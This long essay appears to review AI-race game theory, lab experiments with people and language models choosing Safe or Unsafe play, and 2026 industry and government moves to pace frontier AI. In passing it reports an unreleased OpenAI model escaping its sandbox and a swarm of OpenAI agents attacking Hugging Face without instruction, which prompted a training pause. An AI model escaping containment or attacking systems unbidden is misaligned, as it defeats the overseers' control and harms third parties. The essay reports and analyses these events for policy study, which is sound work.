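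A single poll cannot show a trend, and the paper does not compare repeated polls that asked the same question. Nearly all of the government action dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Most of the evidence concerns how likely a catastrophe is or whether people worry about one, with little on how governments weigh it against winning. Evidence about probability is still relevant, because raising the estimated probability of a catastrophe favors a pause at least as much as raising its estimated severity. In the table above, a government that raised its estimate from 1% to 5% would join a mutual pause at a *C* of 6.8 instead of 38.

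The two governments' actions in 2026 are better evidence, but they are mixed, because they show concern and none of them slowed AI development in either country. In May the governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent then said he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

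Trump's remarks suggest that he thinks the danger is low. In September he played down the need to limit AI development, saying he did not want to lose the edge to China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said the United States would oppose any robust regulation, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

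*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, concedes that the threshold has not been crossed. It infers from investment and rhetoric that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. That inference is too quick, because racing between equal states is a stable outcome for any *C* up to 8.9, so a race could continue between two governments that would both prefer to stop. Talks and inspections could end a race of that kind, but not one between governments whose *C* is below 1.6.

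One commenter on the essay disputes that the race is two-sided, arguing that China mainly wants cheap models in wide use across its industry and that the race for superintelligence is largely an American idea. If that is right, the model implies that the United States, if it leads by a gap of 0.2, does better to pause even if *C* is 0, since it would probably win anyway and racing would only endanger the prize.

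### When one state is more afraid than the other

The model gives both states the same *C*. Roussel and colleagues expect differing beliefs to matter and leave the question for later work, but part of the answer already follows from their formulas, because each state compares its own *C* with its own threshold. If one of two equal states has a *C* of 5 and the other a *C* of 1, and both know this, both race. The more frightened state would pause alone only if its *C* were above 8.9, and that would lower the total risk only from 15% to 12.3%. So between close rivals, the danger of the race depends largely on the less frightened state.

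A government's speeches are weak evidence of what it privately fears. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) describes the contrast between the two governments' public positions at Shenzhen. But Xi used the same gathering to call for wider adoption of AI, and a country that is behind has reason to recommend caution to the one ahead whether or not it is afraid. Roussel and colleagues add that states are not single actors. An American president faces a four-year election cycle, and a *C* that counts the survival of humanity may weigh little against a lead that voters can see before the next election.

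## Experiments on people and AI models in a risky race

The models above assume that each side works out its best choice and makes it. Researchers have tested this by having volunteers race for small sums of real money, which they could lose by being careless.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

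The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race, while the loser kept its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

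The next table gives one player's expected earnings if both players make the same choice in every round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| It plays Unsafe, rival plays Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| It plays Safe, rival plays Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is dominant, and two Unsafe players even do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a coordination game.

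Even then, mutual safety is fragile because a player can gain by cheating just once. A player who chooses Unsafe in one round of a nine-round race finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe, and, as in the 2013 Oxford model, the smallest lead wins the whole prize. Even at the 90% level, that one choice brings only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

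### An earlier model of how carelessness spreads

The experiment grew out of a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Developers in this model copy others who earn more instead of working out a best response, so profitable strategies spread through the population. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start by taking precautions and then copy their rival's last move. Skipping precautions multiplies a developer's speed by *s*, but brings a probability *p* of a setback that destroys its earnings.

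Suppose the prize is so large and so close that nothing else matters. Two careless developers finish *s* times sooner than two careful ones, so on average they earn (1 − *p*)*s* times as much per round. Developers as a group therefore do better with precautions when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Carelessness can still spread above that level, because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. Count half the prize, won at the careful pace, as 1. A careful developer gets 1 against another careful one and 0 against a careless one. A careless developer gets 2(1 − *p*)*s* against a careful one and (1 − *p*)*s* against another careless one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, precautions pay better only when 1 is greater than 3(1 − *p*)*s*, or

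*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would earn more if all were careful but carelessness takes over. With five developers in each race, the zone runs from 33% to 94%.

Han and colleagues conclude that in a short race, regulators should restrain developers only in the dilemma zone, and that regulation could do harm below 33%. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out everyone else an accident might hurt.

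They also try a version in which a setback costs the careful rival its earnings too. This makes almost no difference in a short race, because a careful developer that has lost the prize has little left to lose. In a long race, where most income comes from ordinary products, sharing the loss makes carelessness more common. With their usual payoffs and no monitoring, developers who start carefully and then copy their rival hold their own against careless ones when the risk is above 25% if the loss is private, but only when it is above 50% if the loss is shared. This matches the tables at the start, where a private loss deters more than a shared loss of the same size. Neither version includes a catastrophe worse than losing one's earnings.

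### How people played

Of the experiment's three risk levels, 10% is below the dilemma zone, 60% is inside it and 90% is above it. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

Both predictions failed. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average player chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at the 60% level and 56.4% at the 90% level, counting from the second round. A winner who played Unsafe that often at the 90% level had about a 51% chance of losing everything. Participants' choices in the gambles did not predict how they played.

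After seeing how people played, the researchers added the 10% level, where players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other two levels is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the 10% sessions took place later and with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players at 10% and 23% at 60%. The difference is no longer significant in the regressions, which control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

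So players responded weakly, if at all, to a large change in the danger to themselves. This is only weak evidence that a higher estimate of the risk would not slow a race by itself, because people may be more careless with a £2 prize than a company's board would be with its business.

The rival's last move did predict a player's choice. When the race was level and a player had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 83% (a coefficient of 0.607), which would turn a 50% chance into a 65% chance. An Unsafe choice in the first round was also associated with more Unsafe play later, but this link was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

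Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these numbers as causal effects. Each choice depends on both players' earlier moves, so a rival's last move is partly a response to the player's own. They also found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. In the regression they had planned, which allows some pairs to be more aggressive than others throughout, the effect of a rival's Unsafe move falls to 0.28 and just misses significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from aggressive players being paired with each other.

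The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the published coefficients add up to the opposite effect, with players who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. This could be because people who like to play Unsafe get ahead by doing so. Giving some players a head start at random would test whether being ahead itself affects their choices.

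Earlier experiments on contests make the idea plausible, since people in them often took more risk when their chance of winning was low. It also fits the theory of the laggard's gamble. But in this experiment only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a laggard risked nothing by gambling unless it caught up. In a real race, a catastrophe would also harm those who lost.

### Fitting a model to the players

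Fernández Domingos and Han then used a new version of the evolutionary model to interpret the results. They added a fourth strategy, starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival's moves, because many participants had begun with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. In their main reference case, players copy successful strategies almost without error. At 10% risk, always playing Unsafe wins out, and the model predicts 99% Unsafe play. At 60% risk, starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival wins out, with 98% Unsafe play. At 90% risk, starting with Safe and then copying the rival wins out, with 2% Unsafe play. These predictions are very different from what participants did.

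Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, safe starters succeed at 90% because they fall half a step behind in the first round and stay there, so they never face a setback. In a nine-round race they keep about 17 units, while the winner can expect only 12. Coming second would not protect an AI developer from a shared catastrophe, however.

The researchers had to add a great deal of noise to match the data. In the fitted version, a player who compares two habits has only a 52% chance of adopting the one that earns 10 units more. This version reproduces the small difference between the two higher risk levels and the larger difference between those levels and the 10% level. But the model has two adjustable settings and only three risk levels to match, so the fit is weak evidence that people choose this way.

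### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The next table gives the share of Unsafe choices for the five models with published figures at each risk level. Each model figure comes from only ten races, and the figures for people leave out the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
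|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, played Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, respectively, over the first five rounds. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, and its overall rate suggests that it mostly avoided Unsafe at the 60% risk level too. That is close to the best joint policy in the payoff table. Two copies of one model may coordinate more easily than two strangers, so this does not show that Opus 5 would avoid Unsafe against a different rival.

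GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but the individual players differed. Pham and colleagues sorted 340 people and 420 model players by their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the people. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Opus 5's. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The gap in progress was a better predictor for GPT-5-nano, as was the risk level for two of the Gemini models.

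Instructions strongly affected how the AI models played. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive running their company was cautious and told others that the executive liked risk. Among the models tested this way, moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. If companies come to rely on AI agents for advice about competition, the wording of an agent's instructions may matter more than any caution the model has by default.

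The seven models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model outside that group. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. When shown the consequences of each choice, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%. In another test, replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q changed how much the story around the game affected the model's choices, and the change depended on which letter stood for which option.

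Pham and colleagues also ran the two OpenAI models in races with three, four and five players, and neither model's play became steadily more reckless as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but the pattern reversed when the instructions described a bolder executive. Han and Fernández Domingos also co-wrote this study, so the race experiment still lacks an independent replication.

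### When everyone bears the loss

Climate researchers have run the experiments that come closest to a shared catastrophe. In a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, six people each received €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

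A player who gave a fair share of €20 kept €20 for certain if the group reached the target. If nobody in the group gave anything, each player could expect to keep €4 when the chance of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. At 90%, then, this was a coordination game with a clear best outcome, a known target and a known, shared loss. Even so, only about half the groups at that level reached the target, so fear of a shared loss made restraint possible but did not ensure it. Across all three levels combined, most groups failed.

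Companies and states may find it even harder to cooperate than players in common-fund experiments. Contributions to a common fund add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. In most AI race models, the danger depends on how careful the winning developer is, so the others' care can't make up for its carelessness. But only a few developers lead the AI race, and they can talk to each other, which may make cooperation easier.

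Talking helps in these games. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, although committed free riders ignored the messages. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues tested unequal groups in which, for the first three rounds, three players had to give the maximum and three could not give anything. Those who had kept their money went on giving much less, unless everyone could make non-binding pledges. Pledges let the richer players signal that they would make up the difference, and groups that could make them were much more likely to succeed. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 study that reran the 90% version, also gave players unequal starting sums and found that this left the effort unfairly divided.

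### Not knowing where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups who knew how much restraint was needed to avoid disaster almost always avoided it, even when they were unsure how much damage it would do. When players were unsure how much restraint was needed, cooperation collapsed and the coordination game became a prisoner's dilemma again.

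*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, which measured how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes to undermine cooperation. Players in groups of ten could each buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. To reach a threshold of 150, players had to buy, on average, all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones.

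When the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, buying that chip saves the buyer €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gains €0.20, far below the €1 price. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone wants the others to buy it. The next table repeats this calculation for each version, using the rules of the game.

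| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | About €15, if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | About €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | About €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | About €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | About €0.20 | 0% |

Success disappears at the point where an expensive chip stops being worth its price to the person who buys it.

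Most models of AI races assume that developers don't know how much precaution would prevent a catastrophe, the kind of uncertainty that led to bad outcomes in these experiments. In the 2013 Oxford model, a winner who takes 60% of full precautions has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. This is equivalent to assuming that some minimum level of precaution would prevent one, but that this level is equally likely to be anywhere between none and full. Each small cut then adds only a small risk, which a developer can always find worth taking. If everyone knew that disaster was certain below 80% and impossible at or above it, no developer would gain by cutting from 80% to 79%. On this evidence, rivals who disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be could still restrain themselves if they agreed on what would trigger it. Without that agreement, rivals might not restrain themselves even if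 they all feared extinction.

A real warning would arrive partway through a race, after the players had formed their habits. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of a midway warning on 240 people in groups of six. Some groups knew that they had to raise $120 over ten rounds. Others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and some of those groups received better information about it halfway through. The researchers counted how many groups raised at least $120.

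| What players knew | Groups raising $120 | Average raised |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold was $120 | 90% | $119 |
| It was between $0 and $240 | 30% | $101 |
| Halfway through, they learned it was between $84 and $156 | 40% | $109 |
| Halfway through, they learned it was between $108 and $132 | 70% | $124 |

Groups in all four versions gave similar amounts in the first five rounds. After that, those with the precise warning gave clearly more than those with no warning, while the vague warning made little difference. But with only ten groups in each version, the difference between 70% and 30% is not statistically significant. At $124, the groups with the precise warning still had about a one-in-three chance of disaster. Another $1.30 from each player would have removed that risk.

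People cooperated more than the theory predicted. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that groups would raise about $11 in the Nash equilibrium when the threshold could be anywhere up to $240, but the average group raised nine times as much. Laboratory volunteers may be more generous than rival companies or governments would be, since no shareholder or voter will punish them for giving too much. The gap between what players said and what they did may be more likely to also appear among companies and governments. In earlier experiments of this kind, groups that knew the threshold mostly proposed, pledged and paid similar amounts. When the threshold was uncertain, players pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then paid less than they had pledged.

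## The calls to slow down in 2026

The companies leading the AI race, like the players in the threshold experiments, can now be judged by how closely their actions match their words. In 2026 their leaders said publicly that they feared a catastrophe and wanted to slow down. They proposed rules for everyone, and some also took steps on their own.

### From a shared fear to a shared request

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. It contained no promise to slow down and no conditions for doing so. Within seven months Anthropic released Claude 2, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and Google released Gemini.

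Those releases do not show that the signers were insincere. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the AI models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Most game-theoretic models of AI races leave out this effect of timing. In the 2013 Oxford model, for example, a team can always trade speed for safety at the same rate.

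By July 2026 the calls had become more specific. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They added that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed.

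The signers wanted the ability to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also hoped laboratories would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI was more pessimistic, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The comments were personal, so they are weak evidence of what the signers' employers would do.

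### A pause, an essay and its critics

A month later, on 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Two days later, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI was also slowing the release of new models.

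OpenAI had nevertheless launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a staff meeting at which Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals. Demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. This shortage of computing power gave the company a reason to train less, apart from any fear of AI.

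Amodei published his essay the next day. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

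His plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on common limits to the pace of progress, with government help for some of it. Third, there would be a wider agreement, which would need China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that until then, democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones.

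Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours, though Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Musk had signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, although Berkowitz writes that he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. He announced his own AI company within four months of that letter. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match the embedded evaluators and said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost. He put off OpenAI's stock market listing.

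President Trump pushed back on the calls, and the White House did not want to lose its edge over China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A bluffing company would fail this test, but so would a sincere company in a coordination game, which wants to slow down only if its rivals do.

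On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Whatever its merits, the suit makes it legally riskier for developers to give the public assurances that a coordination game requires. None of the race models includes this risk.

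Eleven days later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and contains no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House had accepted more checks on how companies build AI, but no limit on how fast they build it.

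### What the companies released, and what that shows

Releases continued through the autumn. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Eight days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record.

In China, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its model's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot, which trails the leaders, gave up some capability for safety, unlike the reckless laggard in the game-theoretic models. But the score was still far above the previous version's 33%, and Moonshot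 later made the model's weights public, which nobody can undo.

A release after a warning does not show that a company cut safety. Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and says that it does not mean halting training. A company could test more and still release on its usual schedule, or release nothing and keep racing internally. Anthropic's chart of its progress includes unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report. The delay in releasing them may reflect caution or the normal gap between training and launch.

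Measures of what companies do would be better evidence. In September Anthropic published three: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it added that it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. So by its own account, it would act differently under an agreement.

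Outside evaluators have also begun to examine developers' internal work. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions. Rivals cannot check the redacted evidence themselves, so they must trust METR's judgement. Inspectors of military projects face the same tension between reassuring rivals and protecting secrets.

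### The limits proposed in November and December

In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested using it to set common limits. He conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh that.

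On 30 November both companies made fuller proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves AI, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes Anthropic's immediate plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and to delay pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks.

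Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people and said companies could loosen them as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) quotes them as writing that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. Constantin points out that they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

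They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Heath had reported a pause in August, so either there were two pauses or the accounts disagree on the date. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which drew on a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's pause followed a series of security incidents, whereas Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its six-week delay.

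| Company | What it did or promised alone | What it proposed for every company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave outside evaluators access | The same, by law |
| Anthropic | Will wait 14 days before a new model works on its successors | A wait of 60 to 90 days, by law |
| OpenAI | Paused its most advanced training for a time | Proof of safeguards before passing each capability limit |
| OpenAI | Published its perplexity scores | Common limits based partly on perplexity |

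The second row shows the gap most clearly. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hardly worth commenting on. He compares the danger to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop the car.

Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that Claude will go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, less than a quarter of the shortest delay that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, about the delay Amodei asked for. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models can keep doing research during each wait. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment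 and a first small step, so it may get longer.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that perplexity could serve as a limit. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining and does not capture the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A company at its limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by other means. Pachocki had conceded that the measure misses some gains and is hard to compare between laboratories.

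The experiments on tipping points suggest that this technical dispute matters, because Anthropic and OpenAI agree there is a danger but not yet on a unit for measuring how close it is.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Several companies had already made their own rules depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires before it releases a dangerous model, but allows the company to adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

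Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a broader clause, which says that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume the same in their model. If a second careless developer does add to the danger, the clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards too far.

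In February 2026, according to TIME, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train models whose safeguards were not ready, and said it would delay development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model too, the leader is best placed to pause alone. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in November, so each could reasonably say it did not meet the condition.

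These clauses show that the companies expected their best choice to depend on what their competitors did, though they don't prove that any company has relaxed its safeguards. A developer that always did best by racing would have no reason to promise safeguards unless customers or regulators wanted the promise. But the clauses also mean that one careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

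### How the conduct compares with the models

Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That description fits a coordination game better, since assurance does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. If Martin describes the companies' position correctly, good evidence about each other could be enough to get them to slow down, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma only enforcement would work.

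The coordination game also explains why, in the weeks after 12 September, the heads of four companies agreed on the danger and none of the four stopped. Their endorsements made the fear common knowledge, or close to it, but Anthropic still could not know what OpenAI would do next. The exchange of perplexity curves is a small example of conditional cooperation. OpenAI published first, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". Emery-Xu and colleagues found this kind of disclosure risky between close rivals.

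Models in which each firm chooses a degree of caution describe Anthropic's 14 days better than models with only two choices, pausing and racing. The five firms in the example based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model take some precautions voluntarily, but all of them would gain from a much stricter rule that also applied to their rivals. The law Amodei proposes is four to six times as strict as his experiment.

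Tan's prediction that a warning shot will not slow a race fits these events less well, since OpenAI paused after its own agents misbehaved. But Tan's model concerns the deployment of an AGI that ends the race, which no company has yet faced, and OpenAI was level with Anthropic again by mid-November. Amodei's rule of slowing down by no more than the American lead over China is closer to what Roussel and colleagues would expect of a leader, which is to stay cautious only until its lead becomes too small.

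### A trap or a weak belief

This conduct also has simpler explanations. Berkowitz notes that the September endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections, and that promising restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsh restrictions written by others. Connor Martin thinks the market would push the companies to move fast even if their fear were sincere, as both were preparing to list at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in the week of the endorsements. When Anthropic, by then a listed company, announced its 14-day wait, its shares rose about 8%, so investors evidently did not expect the wait to cost much.

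The same pattern would appear if some companies feared the danger less than others. Among close rivals, the least frightened one largely sets the pace, so a company that truly feared a catastrophe and one that only said so would both keep building. Each may also think it is the safer developer. Amodei hopes that Anthropic makes the whole industry less dangerous than it would otherwise be. Such a belief can turn fear into a reason to stay ahead, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Amodei denies that he is arguing for a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it.

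The 2013 model shows how hard it is to tell a developer who greatly fears a catastrophe but is trapped in a race from one who fears it only mildly. In the version where two teams do not know anyone's capability and enmity is 1, each team takes half of full precautions if both consider a catastrophe no worse than losing and µ, the importance of capability, is 1. Each also takes half if both consider a catastrophe five times as bad as losing and µ is 0.2. An observer who saw every precaution but could not measure µ would not know which pair feared a catastrophe more.

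Support for a rule would not show whether a company believes in the danger either. A rule requiring full precautions from both teams makes each team better off whether the teams are mildly worried or frightened, so both pairs would support it. If a safe win is worth 1, each mildly worried team gains 0.25 from the rule and each frightened team gains 2.25. A frightened team would therefore accept a loss up to nine times as large to get the rule. Because a company can gain from some rules whatever it believes, evidence about its beliefs has to come from what it gives up. A speed limit, for instance, might suit the company that is ahead when it takes effect.

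OpenAI's pause and its delayed listing are the best evidence of this kind so far. But only OpenAI knows how much it gave up, and the pause followed security failures that would have worried even a company with no fear of human extinction. A rival's verified restraint would be a better test. If OpenAI's evaluators confirmed that it had adopted a 60-day wait and Anthropic kept its wait at 14 days, Anthropic could no longer justify the shorter wait by citing uncertainty about OpenAI, though it could still cite competition from China.
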